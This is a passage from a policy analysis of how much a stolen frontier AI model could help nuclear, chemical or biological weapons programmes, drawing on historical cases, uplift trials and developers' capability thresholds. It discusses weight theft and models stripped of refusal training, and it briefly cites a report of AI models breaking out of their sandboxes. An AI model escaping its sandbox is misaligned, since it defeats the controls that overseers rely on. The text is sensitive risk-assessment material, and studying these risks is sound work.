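Puri first collected test results for more than 5,000 open-weight models from a public leaderboard and averaged each model's scores on six standard tests. The model size needed to average 35% had fallen about tenfold in a year. The best model on the leaderboard averaged 52%. Many of the paper's online sources were accessed in May 2025, so the year measured probably ended well before the paper appeared in January 2026. Puri acknowledges that developers may have tuned some models to the tests, which would make progress look faster than it was.

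The second part estimates how much computing one person would need for campaigns of disinformation, targeted email fraud, voice cloning or faked images. Puri based each campaign on a real case and broke it into pieces of text, sound and images. Measurements on an older data-centre chip showed how much computing each piece took, and repeated simulations with different assumptions gave a range for the whole campaign. For every campaign, a single chip that US export rules did not restrict could have handled much of the range, and ten of the older chips could have handled even the highest estimates.

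Lowering the thresholds enough to stop the harmful campaigns would first stop a great deal of legitimate work. Puri measured five ordinary uses of AI, including protein research and transcribing customer service calls, and all of them needed more computing than any of the campaigns. One typical academic experiment used enough to generate hundreds of millions of pieces of fake content. Puri concludes that policies based on computing power have a serious blind spot, and suggests adding tests of what models can do, better defensive tools, and safeguards around the materials and data an attacker would need.

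Puri accepts that limits on computing power still help against threats that grow with scale, such as mass surveillance or swarms of automated drones, but says that designing a deadly pathogen might need very little computing and still cause catastrophic harm. The pathogen example is the closest to the stolen-model scenario, but Puri only asserts it. None of the simulated campaigns involved a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon, and Puri concedes that nobody has fully shown that models this small could carry out even the simulated campaigns.

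If small models keep improving at anything like this rate, they will eventually match today's frontier models while running on much cheaper machines. That would reduce both the memory problem and the reason to steal a particular model. But a tenfold reduction at a modest score on general tests is weak evidence of how soon a small model could match a frontier model on problems that specialists find hard.

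Gupta and Reddie, of the University of California, Berkeley, go further than Puri. They argue that American policy has come to treat computing power as a stand-in for the danger of AI weapons without defining that danger, which made the Framework easy to bargain away once industry objected. Their examples include small models that the Ukrainian military runs on hardware about one-fourteenth as powerful as an H200, and leading models that Chinese companies trained on chips that complied with the export rules. They want governments to judge AI systems by their capabilities and intended uses.

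Their military examples are mostly systems built for one task, such as recognising targets in images. A stolen frontier model differs because its broad knowledge of science came from an enormous amount of computing. The amount used in training may therefore still be a reasonable clue to which models would be most dangerous if stolen. But the developer has already done that computing by the time a thief has the weights, using chips that the export controls were never meant to keep from the developer.

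## What has separated a weapon design from a working weapon?

A few servers can handle a small team's questions, so a shortage of computing is unlikely to keep the team from getting answers. Those answers would not necessarily bring it close to a weapon. Several weapons programmes of the past eighty years had plenty of expert knowledge and no AI, and many still fell well short of what their leaders wanted. The reasons differed a good deal between nuclear, chemical and biological weapons.

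### Nuclear weapons

In the spring of 1964 the Lawrence Livermore laboratory, an American nuclear weapons centre, asked two young physicists to design a bomb using only published sources. The laboratory called this the Nth Country Experiment, after analysts' term for whichever state might be the next to acquire nuclear weapons. The National Security Archive (2025), a research institute that publishes declassified American records, has reconstructed the exercise from heavily censored reports.

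David Dobson and David Pipkorn had only recently finished their doctorates. Robert Selden, another young physicist, joined them in 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. They could use the laboratory's computers but not secret documents. They could communicate with the committee overseeing them only in writing, so that nobody's facial expression could give them a hint. Their task was to design a weapon that would produce a "militarily significant" explosion and that a small nation could build in small numbers to change its standing abroad.

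The laboratory expected the work to take a year. Dobson and Selden finished their draft report in December 1966, after about three person-years of work, and the design had a "hypothetical test" the following April. They then briefed officials around the country without knowing whether the bomb would have worked. After their final briefing, at Livermore, the veteran weapons designer James Frank told them it would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order of magnitude as the Hiroshima bomb. It was too big for a missile but would have fitted in an aeroplane or a truck.

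Capable people could therefore design a crude bomb from open literature nearly sixty years ago. Frank did not think just any three physicists could have done it, since the laboratory selected its researchers strictly and these three were in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates. They also knew from the start that a bomb was possible, unlike the scientists of the Manhattan Project. A language model could save people this good at most some part of three person-years on a first design, though it might save weaker physicists more. For a thermonuclear weapon, which is far more powerful, Dobson and Selden saw no way to produce a credible design without a test explosion.

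The bomb designed in the experiment was never built, and the design would have been a small part of its cost. A nuclear weapon needs fissile material, in practice plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and making either takes an industrial plant. Plutonium was the major expense in the experiment's own cost estimate. A reactor and processing plants would have cost about $60 million at the prices of the time, plus about $10 million a year to run, including wages for several hundred people.

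#### What the Soviet Union gained from spies

In his introduction to the briefings, Frank recalled a common belief after the Second World War that the bomb had a secret that a spy could pass to another country on a few sheets of paper. He accepted that stolen blueprints might convey some basic facts, but said most technical people would expect understanding to be much harder to transfer.

Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the British team at Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence a sketch of the American bomb with its components and important dimensions. The historian David Holloway believed that stolen secrets had cut "months or even years" from the Soviet programme, according to a summary of his work by the Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995).

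Other estimates are similar. In 1950 Gordon Dean, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, said that Fuchs had sped up the Soviet work by one to two years, according to a newspaper report in Papers Past, *Great Help Given Russia by British Spy*. Salon's *The spy who changed everything* (2017) reports that Georgy Flerov, a physicist who had worked on the Soviet bomb, told an interviewer decades later that the spies had saved one or two years at most. History Today's *Catching Fuchs* gives a more recent estimate of six months to two years.

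These are judgements about a history that did not happen, and some of the people making them had a stake in the answer. In the 1990s former Soviet intelligence officers claimed that their information was behind the Soviet success. The scientists were furious and published the secret record to show what they had done themselves. Flerov was on the scientists' side, and Dean was explaining why the American monopoly had ended so soon. The two still gave nearly the same figure, which makes it more believable.

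The Soviet scientists freely admitted that the intelligence had helped them avoid false trails, but it left many questions they had to answer themselves. Flerov pointed out that the Soviet Union still had to make its own conventional explosives, reactors and plutonium. It also needed a source of uranium. Mellor (2021), in *Soviet uranium boosters*, traces the Soviet bomb back to a radium mine in Central Asia and to scientists who had prospected for radioactive minerals long before the spying on Los Alamos.

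Fuchs is an imperfect guide to what a stolen AI model could do. He described a bomb that the Americans had built and tested, so Soviet scientists could have some confidence in the design once they trusted him. A team using a stolen model would have no such assurance about the model's answers. But the team could question its copy many times a day, which the Soviet scientists could not do with Fuchs.

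#### The design Libya did not use

Libya had a weapon design but almost nothing else it needed to build a weapon. Its supplier was the Khan network, a black-market group around the Pakistani nuclear scientist Abdul Qadeer Khan. Libya first said it had decided in 1995 to pursue uranium enrichment with Khan's help. Investigators later established that the contacts had begun about a decade earlier than Libya had admitted, according to the Arms Control Association's *Libya Adds New Pieces to Its Nuclear History*. The network kept selling technology to Libya until 2003, according to SIPRI's *Libya's renunciation of nuclear, biological*, and Libya gave up its weapons programmes at the end of that year.

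In 2004 the IAEA, the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, reported that Libya had received documents on how to design and make a nuclear weapon. Yet according to the IAEA (2008), Libya told inspectors that its enrichment programme was at an early stage, with no industrial plant and no enriched uranium. The Los Angeles Times (2008) described the country as far from obtaining nuclear weapons. It also reported that the network that supplied Libya had been putting most of its sensitive documents into electronic form, so that people could email them or carry them on a memory stick. Unlike an electronic design or a model's weights, an enrichment plant cannot be copied easily.

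Libya also had trouble running the programme. *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3* (Eden, Egert and colleagues, 2016) cites research by Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer on the failed nuclear programmes of Libya and Iraq. In both countries, scientists and officials who feared the dictator gave unrealistic accounts of their progress. Libya never got as far as trying to build a bomb from the design, so its case doesn't show whether better technical advice would have helped it succeed.

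#### How fissile material limits the value of a design

A simple model shows why access to fissile material matters so much. Suppose a programme works on its design and its material at the same time, and then builds the weapon:

time to a first weapon = max(*D*, *M*) + *A*

*D* is the time needed for the design, *M* the time needed to get the material, and *A* the time needed to build the weapon once both are ready. With invented values of three years for *D*, six for *M* and one for *A*, the total is seven years, because the design and material work overlap. An adviser who halves the design time does not shorten the total, because the material still takes six years. If the group already has the material, *M* is zero and the total is four years, which the same adviser cuts to two and a half.

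Controls on fissile material therefore block one route to a bomb and also make anything else a group might know less useful. The National Security Archive calls access to such material the most significant barrier to the spread of nuclear weapons. The controls work only as well as the guards and record-keeping at the sites that hold the material. Selden, who later became the US Air Force's chief scientist, thought after the attacks of September 2001 that even terrorists could build a bomb if they were "really technically savvy" and had a lot of resources.

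### Chemical weapons

Chemical weapons do not depend on a single scarce material of this kind. Many of their ingredients have civilian uses, and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo made chemical weapons and killed people with them.

Aum grew out of a yoga studio in Tokyo in the 1980s and came to believe that it should hasten the end of the world. Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* reports that it had about 10,000 members in Japan by 1995, some two dozen properties, and offices in the United States, Germany and Russia. It spent millions of dollars on unconventional weapons and built substantial facilities for them. About a dozen people in the leader's inner circle carried out the attacks. Ordinary members helped staff the production sites, probably often without knowing what the sites were for.

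The Aum Shinrikyo cult reportedly made small quantities of several chemical agents and tried to assassinate people with some of them. Most of these attempts failed, but one killed a man in Osaka in December 1994. The cult made more of one nerve agent and killed people with it on several occasions. In the worst attack, on the Tokyo underground on 20 March 1995, thirteen people eventually died and more than 5,500 were injured, according to *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists* (Zanders, 2016).

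This was a terrible crime, but a small result for a group that wanted an apocalypse and had years, money and trained scientists. The way the cult worked partly explains this. In 1990 police arrested three of its leaders for buying land fraudulently. The police did not know that the cult was building a chemical weapons plant on that land, but Aum expected a raid and dismantled its chemical and biological facilities. Bleek also describes short attention spans and a habit of dismissing technical problems. The leaders who pursued nerve agents were also interested in earthquake machines and giant mirrors in space.

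Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, led a study of Aum that drew on long interviews with its members. He concluded that chemical weapons were more viable for terrorists than biological ones. He said growing bacteria takes a hands-on feel, while in chemistry "if you're appropriately trained, you follow the recipe" (CNAS, *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat*, 2011). If he is right, written advice is more useful in chemistry than in biology. But that would also be true of advice from books and colleagues, so a stolen model might not give trained chemists much that they lacked.

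#### The drug-discovery demonstration of 2022

The best-known example of AI and chemical weapons involved no language model. A Swiss arms control conference invited Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, an American company that uses AI to look for new drugs, to speak about how such technology could be misused. The company's researchers had never considered the question. *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues, 2022), a short commentary, describes what they did to prepare.

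The company's software was a small generative model that generated new molecules. It normally avoided toxic ones, but for this exercise the researchers made it favour them. Within hours it had generated 40,000 molecules that it rated as highly toxic, including a known nerve agent and others that appeared even more toxic, according to King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022). Fabio Urbina, one of the researchers, said in Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons* that the process was no different from the company's ordinary work.

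The company did not make any of the molecules, so the toxicity ratings were predictions. The exercise did not establish how many of the new molecules anyone could produce, store or use. But the researchers warned that many companies make chemicals to order and that few checks would stop a dangerous request.

The demonstration was an effective warning to the drug industry. It is much less informative about a stolen frontier model, because a specialised program could already propose such molecules in 2022. It also stopped at the design. Aum had used an agent that chemists had known about for decades, and its difficulties were not in designing one.

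### Biological weapons

Biological weapons programmes have achieved the least for their effort. The United States spent almost three decades on one and built complete facilities for research, production and testing, but never produced a weapon that suited its armed forces. The Soviet Union devoted even more money and people to its programme, and continued it in secret after signing the 1972 treaty banning such weapons. It made large quantities of several agents but fell short of its own goals.

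In *Barriers to Bioweapons*, Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley blames much of this on organisation and management. She later expanded the argument into a book, which Eden and colleagues review. For the book, she interviewed former participants in both programmes and spent two years doing fieldwork in Kazakhstan. The Soviet facilities were far apart, their managers were rivals, and frightened staff falsified results. Secrecy made all of this worse, because scientists who cannot talk freely learn more slowly. Iraq and South Africa ran smaller programmes that chose people for loyalty over competence.

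Tacit knowledge underlies the organisational problems. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, drawing on the sociologist Harry Collins, distinguishes two kinds. The first could be put into words, but in practice people only notice it and pass it on when they work side by side. The second is too complex or too unconscious to put into words, and newcomers pick it up through long collaboration. In one of her examples, a team spent ten years preparing a virus experiment and four more carrying it out. The eight-page journal article that followed could not contain everything the team had learned.

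If this is right, a programme can have the literature, the equipment and people with the right degrees, and still fail. Kathleen Vogel, who has worked closely with Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, made a related criticism in a talk written up by Patel (2013). She argued that American intelligence analysts concentrate on written knowledge and forget the tacit knowledge a weapon also requires.

Aum's biological programme was also led by people with formal training but without the practical experience the work called for. Its head had a degree in agricultural and veterinary medicine and had gone on to doctoral studies in virology, and another senior member was a medical doctor. The cult released material from buildings and trucks several times between 1990 and 1993, but is not known to have harmed anyone. Bleek thinks that if the cult had solved one problem, others would still have stopped it. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley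 adds that the cult lost practical knowledge when it moved its work from Tokyo to Mount Fuji because of security fears.

Bleek is cautious about taking reassurance from this because he thinks Aum's bungling contributed as much to the outcome as the difficulty of the task did, and that a later group might be less inept. The cult also kept trying after each failure and eventually switched to chemical weapons, which worked.

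#### Objections to the reading of the record

Jacques Hymans, a political scientist who has reached similar conclusions about nuclear programmes, admires the book but finds a serious gap in it, because Ben Ouagrham-Gormley never says exactly what would count as success. A military wants a weapon it can aim, store and use without harming its own troops, but someone who only wants to kill many people needs none of that. Hymans points to a 1979 accident in which a Soviet military facility leaked anthrax near the city of Sverdlovsk. He says it might have killed tens of thousands if the wind had been blowing towards the city. By the book's own dates, the Soviet programme was then still years away from testing its anthrax weapon on a large scale.

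Ben Ouagrham-Gormley counts South Africa's programme as a failure, but Hymans notes that its main assignment was to produce weapons for assassination, and that death squads used them extensively.

He also asks how the Soviet programme achieved anything if its management was as bad as she says. She answers that the country had a long tradition of research in the relevant sciences. Hymans suggests that the programme's size and fragmentation may also have protected its scientists from political interference. Alexander Montgomery, another reviewer, concludes that because the Soviet programme had so many problems, its poor results with genetic engineering are a weak test of what the technique could do in a better-run programme.

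A small team of specialists working in one building would avoid some of the problems the Soviets had, such as rivalry between ministries. The research Ben Ouagrham-Gormley draws on also suggests that scientists do best when they work close together and share ideas freely. But a small team has fewer kinds of expertise, and experience in one branch of biology does not transfer easily to another. A model with some knowledge of every branch might fill some of those gaps, if it can supply what the missing colleague would have known.

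### Can a model supply tacit knowledge?

In the RAND paper *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) think tacit knowledge can largely be put into words. They argue that safety assessments have relied too heavily on it as a barrier and may be creating a false sense of security. One of their examples is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complicated chemical syntheses to build a bomb. From this case and past efforts to document work with viruses, they derive a list of the elements that make a technical project succeed, which they say language models can describe.

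They then asked three models from 2024 about a demanding laboratory task relevant to dangerous viruses. They report that all three gave accurate instructions and guidance, and conclude that models could already guide a motivated person towards a biological weapon. One of the three was Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model, so nobody needed to steal a model to get that much help.

The best argument that a model could help is that "tacit" knowledge is often just knowledge that nobody has written down, or that is scattered across many places. Past programmes could not put questions to their documents. With a model, a team can get a step explained in three different ways, work through what went wrong, and get suggestions for what to check next, much as it could with an experienced colleague. If the first of Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's two kinds of tacit knowledge accounts for most of the difficulty,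 this could remove much of the barrier that past programmes seem to have faced.

Their evidence is weaker than their argument. The conversations alone cannot show whether a person following the advice, even if it was accurate, would have succeeded. The Norwegian example concerns chemistry, where Danzig also thought a trained person could follow a recipe, so it provides little evidence about work with living organisms.

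Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argued in a podcast described by George Mason University (2024), where she teaches, that AI does not remove the barrier, because new tools create new problems that take new expertise to solve. Her best argument is the historical record. The superpowers had experienced scientists who could question one another in person, which is better than any document, yet moving the work to another site or team still caused long delays and repeated failures. Passing on the same skills through an adviser that has never handled the equipment should be harder still. But the programmes she studied had all ended by the mid-1990s, and she spoke in January 2024, when the best models were much weaker than those of 2026.

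A well-designed trial could settle part of this. Scientists with laboratory experience would attempt a harmless task outside their own specialism, some with only written sources, some with a model as well, and some with a colleague who had done it before. If the model helped nearly as much as the colleague, the result would favour Brent and McKelvey's view. If people with the model failed at the same points as people with only written sources, while those with a colleague succeeded, the knowledge would be tacit in the stronger sense. The task would have to be too hard for most people to finish without help, a requirement that Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) stress in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, after a pilot study with novices. Even if the result were clear, the trial would not have tested the months of secret, coordinated work that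 a weapon would take.

### How the barriers compare

| | Nuclear | Chemical | Biological |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Materials** | Scarce fissile material that governments guard | Many ingredients with civilian uses | Organisms that occur in nature and reproduce |
| **Facilities** | Large industrial plants | Production sites that a rich private group could build | Equipment that is mostly common in civilian laboratories |
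| **Testing** | Perhaps unnecessary for a crude bomb, but essential for a thermonuclear one | Chemicals behave fairly predictably, though several of Aum's attacks failed | Living organisms change and respond to handling, so results vary |
| **Organisation** | Hundreds of staff over several years | A small core with many helpers, vulnerable to police attention | Close teamwork over years, which secrecy disrupts |
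| **Knowledge** | Able physicists reached a crude design from open sources | Written instructions carry trained people a long way | Practical skill matters most, but scholars dispute how far a model can replace it |

Aum allows a rough comparison of the three kinds of weapon, because the same leaders pursued all of them with the same money in the same few years. Their nuclear effort seems to have got little further than buying land in Australia to look for uranium. Their biological attacks harmed nobody, as far as is known, but their chemical attacks killed people. The cult did not put equal effort into each, but this order of success matches what the table would lead us to expect for a private group in the 1990s.

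Governments can monitor a nuclear programme's plants and materials regardless of what its scientists know. They have much less protection of this kind against biological weapons, so more depends on how hard the practical skills are to acquire. Misjudging how much tacit knowledge matters would therefore do the most damage in biology. If Brent and McKelvey are right, the main barrier to biological weapons is weaker than the historical record suggests. A similar mistake about nuclear weapons would matter less as long as governments kept control of fissile material.

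In all three fields, people had to make the design work with their own equipment and find out whether it did. In the early 2000s, the United States government tried to resume making a material for the warheads of Trident missiles, after many of the specialists had retired. Alex Spelling, another of the book's reviewers, recounts that the attempt ran into technical problems and rising costs. The government struggled even though it had built these warheads before and had legal access to the plants, records and fissile material.

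## How much does a model help people who are already experts?

Nobody seems to have published a laboratory trial of how much a model helps experts. The public evidence is mostly small trials in which scientists wrote plans on paper, ratings by specialists who questioned a model themselves, and developers' judgements based on both. Most of it comes from Anthropic and concerns its own models.

"Expert" has two meanings in this research. Most of the trials recruited biologists or chemists with doctorates who had never worked on the kind of problem in the test. The rating exercises used people from the relevant specialisms, such as virologists and scientists who work on defence against chemical weapons. A team with a stolen model could include both, and the two groups seem to benefit differently.

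### Scientists planning on paper

*Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes an early trial that OpenAI ran with GPT-4. Fifty biologists with doctorates and fifty students with some training in biology worked on planning tasks related to biological threats. Some had only the internet, and the others had GPT-4 as well. Graders marked the answers out of ten for accuracy and completeness. GPT-4 raised the experts' average mark by 0.88 for accuracy and 0.82 for completeness, and the students' by 0.25 for accuracy and 0.41 for completeness.

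These gains were small enough to be due to chance, and GPT-4 is far behind today's models. The trial is still interesting because the experts gained more than the students, while many people in the public debate assume novices have the most to gain.

Two other early studies found no clear benefit. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, RAND, 2024) compared attack plans by 36 people, from novices to experts, and found little difference between plans made with a model and plans made without one. The models still refused some requests, which a stolen and altered model would not do. *Foundation models may exhibit staged progression in novel CBRN threat disclosure* (Esvelt, 2025) asked biologists to predict the consequences of a hazard they did not know. Those with a model did slightly worse, partly because its invented facts misled them, though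 this difference too could have been chance.

Anthropic's later trials are more relevant to a stolen model. In 2025 it asked biologists with doctorates to write complete laboratory instructions for a difficult virology procedure. Those who could use Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 1.97 times the score of those who had only the internet.

In April 2026 Anthropic published a similar trial of a version of Claude Mythos Preview without refusal training. The participants again had doctorates in biology but no background in weapons or biodefence. Six had only the internet, ten had Claude Opus 4.6 and twelve had Mythos Preview. Each participant had 16 hours. The company also ran Mythos Preview on the task five times on its own. Graders marked the work out of 96 points, 18 of which were critical, meaning that an error on any one of them would make the whole procedure fail.

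| Who wrote the protocol | Number | Average critical errors, out of 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Biologists with Opus 4.5 (earlier trial) | 10 | 5.6 |
| Biologists with Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Biologists with Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Mythos Preview alone | 5 runs | 4.0 |

The biologists with Mythos Preview reportedly earned 64% of the available marks on average, compared with 37% for those with only the internet. Anthropic describes the difference as significant. But nobody produced a complete protocol. The best protocol written with Mythos Preview had two critical errors, as did the best one written with Opus 4.6.

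The groups were so small that modest differences between them mean little. Protocols written with Opus 4.6 contained more critical errors than those written with the older Opus 4.5, but there is little reason to think the newer model gives worse advice. The Opus 4.5 group spread its 16 hours over four days instead of three, and Anthropic warns that such differences in conditions may explain some of the results.

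To judge a stolen model, the control group should have had an open-weight model as well as internet access. The closest comparison available here is between Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6, an older and weaker model, which differed by about two critical errors.

Involving a biologist made no visible difference to the quality of the protocols. The five that Mythos Preview wrote alone averaged slightly fewer critical errors than those that people wrote with it. Biologists working outside their specialism apparently could not find and correct most of the model's mistakes.

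Specialists in the field might do better, and this affects how much an improvement in the model is worth to them. Suppose that a plan contains *n* critical errors, and that the team has the same chance *q* of finding and fixing each one:

P(no critical errors left) = *q*ⁿ

Suppose one model makes seven such errors and a better one makes four, which is close to the averages for Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. A team that catches half of all errors would end up with a sound plan 0.8% of the time with the first model and 6.3% with the second. A team that catches nine in ten would go from 48% to 66%. The better model improves the stronger team's chances by 18 percentage points and the weaker team's by less than 6.

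The values of *q* are invented, and some real errors are harder to find than others. The last few errors may be ones that only a handful of people in the world would notice. Still, the example shows how a model can be more dangerous when specialists use it than when generalists do, even if the specialists need it less.

### What specialists report

Anthropic also asked more than a dozen specialists to question Mythos Preview about weapons scenarios and rate how much it helped, from 0 to 4. A 0 means the model offers nothing useful beyond textbooks or a simple web search. A 2 means it saves an expert meaningful time, a 3 means it compares with consulting a knowledgeable specialist, and a 4 means it offers the kind of rare insight only a world-leading expert could give. The median rating was 2. Two biologists gave it a 3, and nobody gave it a 4.

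The specialists valued the model most for speed and breadth, because it could condense weeks of reading across several fields into one session. Several thought it helped most where they knew least, but one warned that this impression might be partly false, since people are worse at noticing errors outside their own field. A virologist may learn a great deal about engineering from a model and also accept more bad advice about it. A team with both a virologist and an engineer could get the benefit and have someone to catch the mistakes.

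Tests of later models also suggest that the user's own knowledge matters. Anthropic reported that in chemistry, Mythos 5 performed better the more expertise its user had. It also reported that Mythos 5.1 users who knew how to challenge the model caught more of its errors, while others carried them into their plans. The model's first plans tended to be optimistic, and some of its precise-looking figures were guesses.

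In a separate trial of Mythos Preview, ten biologists with doctorates each had up to 16 hours to develop a scenario for a catastrophic attack. Outside graders found no plan that was both likely to succeed and substantially helped by the model. The specialists who worked with the same model did produce scenarios they considered largely feasible. Anthropic does not count this as strong evidence of uplift, because it thinks such experts could develop a credible scenario without the model. It concludes that the model strengthens abilities people already have.

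#### Can a generalist with a model match a specialist?

The strongest public sign that a model can replace specialist knowledge comes from a harmless task. For Anthropic's June 2026 assessment of Mythos 5, six biologists with doctorates each worked with a skilled language model user and had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from an imaginary engineered disease. Three of the biologists specialized in plant disease. Two of the three teams without a specialist beat all three specialist teams on both scientific quality and feasibility. The graders estimated that the work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI, or 72.5 on average.

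Six teams are too few to show that generalists do better with the model than specialists do. If all six teams had been equally good, generalists would still have taken the top two places one time in five. The result suggests that the model narrowed the gap between the two groups. But every team had the model, so the exercise did not measure how much it helped anyone. The number of days saved is the graders' guess.

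When Anthropic repeated the exercise with Mythos 5.1, the two specialist teams did slightly better than the three generalist teams because they noticed technical details, including a trade-off missing from the model's advice. The graders could not reliably tell which submissions came from specialists. Seven of the nine participants thought they could not have completed the task without the model.

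A new version of the exercise followed in November 2026 for Mythos 5.2. The blogger thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the results from Anthropic's system card. A team of specialists submitted the highest-rated report, but no report so far had scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The graders estimated that the work would have taken 15 working days without the model. The equivalent estimate for Opus 5.5's help was 8.4 days. These estimates can't be compared with the 72.5 days from June because the tasks were different.

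All of these exercises suggest that a small team could use a model to cover fields in which it has no specialist. Such gaps in expertise were one of the weaknesses of small teams in past weapons programmes. The exercises provide much less evidence about how much a model helps specialists within their own field. The best public evidence on that is the specialists' median rating of 2 out of 4.

### Why results for novices do not settle the matter

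The largest trials have tested novices, with mixed results. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) had 153 novices attempt a series of real laboratory tasks. Of the people with language models, 5.2% completed the core series, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet. Pooling the results of the individual tasks gave an estimated 1.4-fold improvement from the models, but the plausible range ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the models could have made people somewhat worse or more than twice as good.

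Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested novices on computer-based biology questions in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without, and they did better than experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. The models did better on their own than the novices did using them.

The two studies are compatible if a model can supply facts that novices lack but can't give them hands-on skill. Experts already have that skill and many of the facts, so the weak laboratory result might understate how much a model could help them, while the strong result on written questions might overstate it.

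Novice results also depend on basic skills that experts already have. When only about one person in twenty in either group completes a series of tasks, the trial has little chance of detecting whether a model gives better advice on the difficult parts. Experienced scientists would reach those parts more often.

### The missing laboratory trial

As of early December 2026, no one appears to have published a trial measuring how much a language model helps experts in a laboratory. In December 2025, OpenAI reported an experiment in which scientists tried a model's suggested improvements to a common laboratory procedure. The experiment tested whether the model had good ideas, but didn't compare scientists who had a model with scientists who had none.

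Written plans are a poor substitute for laboratory results. Anthropic says that even a protocol with full marks in its virology trial would be a long way from successful work, because the procedure is hard even for experts. It also could not test the biological designs that Mythos 5 produced. Graders' marks measure whether a plan convinces other specialists, who can miss a problem that would show up in the first week of laboratory work, or reject an unusual plan that would have succeeded.

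A plan also leaves out everything that happens afterwards, such as working out why a step failed, and the dispute about tacit knowledge matters most at that stage.

Expert trials are hard to run because experienced scientists are scarce and expensive, and laboratory work takes weeks or months. The model tested may be out of date by the time the results are published. Hong and colleagues, for example, used models from mid-2025 and published in 2026. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that the score on one test of scientific research tasks rose from 52.6% for Fable 5.1, released in September, to 74.6% for Fable 5.2, released in November. The test covers computer-based work, so it can't show how much a model would help in a laboratory, but a rise that large in ten weeks makes it risky to rely on results from the year before. Anthropic says it is supporting longer studies of tacit knowledge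 and laboratory skills.

### What developers' thresholds mean

Developers use results like these to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold that calls for stronger safeguards. Above its "High" level, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, in its version of April 2025, had a "Critical" level for helping experts create highly dangerous new threats. Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological (CB) weapons:

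- CB-1 concerns known weapons. A model reaches it if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make or obtain and use a weapon that could cause a catastrophe.
- CB-2 concerns novel weapons. As Anthropic defined it in June 2026, a model reaches it if it can take the place of the scarce experts whom a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit.

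Neither CB-1 nor CB-2 quite fits specialists who consult a stolen model about a known weapon. They have more training than the people CB-1 describes, and their weapon is not novel enough for CB-2. The distinction between the two levels makes sense for deciding how to sell a model, but a model below CB-2 could still save such a team months of work.

The wording of CB-2 has also changed. In April 2026 it still covered a model that could "significantly help" threat actors, such as a team of moderate means with expert support, to produce weapons far more destructive than past catastrophes such as COVID-19. Anthropic admitted that on a very literal reading Mythos Preview and many other models already did this, because they made such people more productive. It said it was concerned about a much larger change, like having constant access to a world-leading expert, and would probably revise the text.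 By June the definition required the model to replace the expert. Anthropic explained its reasons openly, and the new wording is clearer, but it allows a model to help experts substantially without crossing CB-2.

The company's judgements during 2026 show how far apart those two things can be:

| Model | Month in 2026 | Anthropic's judgement on CB-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February | Not yet able to help well-resourced actors with novel weapons |
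| Mythos Preview | April | Not crossed |
| Mythos 5 | June | Not crossed, but near the border |
| Opus 5 | July | Not crossed |
| Mythos 5.1 | September | Not crossed |
| Mythos 5.2 | November | Not crossed |

In February Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rated the risk from novel weapons as low, "but with substantial uncertainty". Four months later Anthropic thought Mythos 5 could probably speed up the work of well-resourced expert teams on novel biological weapons and materially raise their chances of success. This is why it said the model without safeguards could significantly uplift such teams. It still placed Mythos 5 below CB-2 because the model rarely had original ideas, recovered poorly from serious errors and often went along with flawed plans instead of questioning them.

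In the same assessment, Anthropic thought that a highly sophisticated state that made a determined attempt could have a significant chance of accessing the model's biological capabilities without the safeguards, for instance by stealing the weights. It did not believe that such states were making this a priority. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* said more generally that access to the raw capabilities of frontier models could accelerate state weapons programmes.

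The September judgement on Mythos 5.1 was firmer than the one in June, even though Anthropic considered the new model modestly more capable. The crop exercise may be part of the reason. In June the success of the generalist teams was among the company's strongest evidence that a model might be approaching CB-2, but in September the specialists were slightly ahead again. Only five or six teams took part each time, so the change could easily be due to chance. Biologists who rated both models also thought Mythos 5.1 helped them no more than Mythos 5 had, and in some cases less.

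Anthropic offers Mythos 5.2, the most capable and most recent of these models, only to vetted organisations. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the version for general use still reroutes most biology research tasks. thezvi agreed with the decision that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed CB-2, but complained that Anthropic had not said what result would have changed it. Unless Anthropic specifies such a result, the gradual rise that Wallace and colleagues warned of with open-weight releases could go unnoticed here too.

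### Can outsiders check the judgements?

Anthropic has a commercial interest in these decisions, since stronger safeguards make its models less useful to paying customers in biology. It also decides which tests to run and what to publish. It has still published more of this kind of evidence than its competitors, so the large amount of evidence about Claude does not show that it is more dangerous than its rivals. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (July 2025) credited only Anthropic, out of seven leading developers, with a trial that measured how much a model helped people with weapons planning. That trial gave groups of eight to ten people up to two days, and the consulting firm Deloitte graded their plans.

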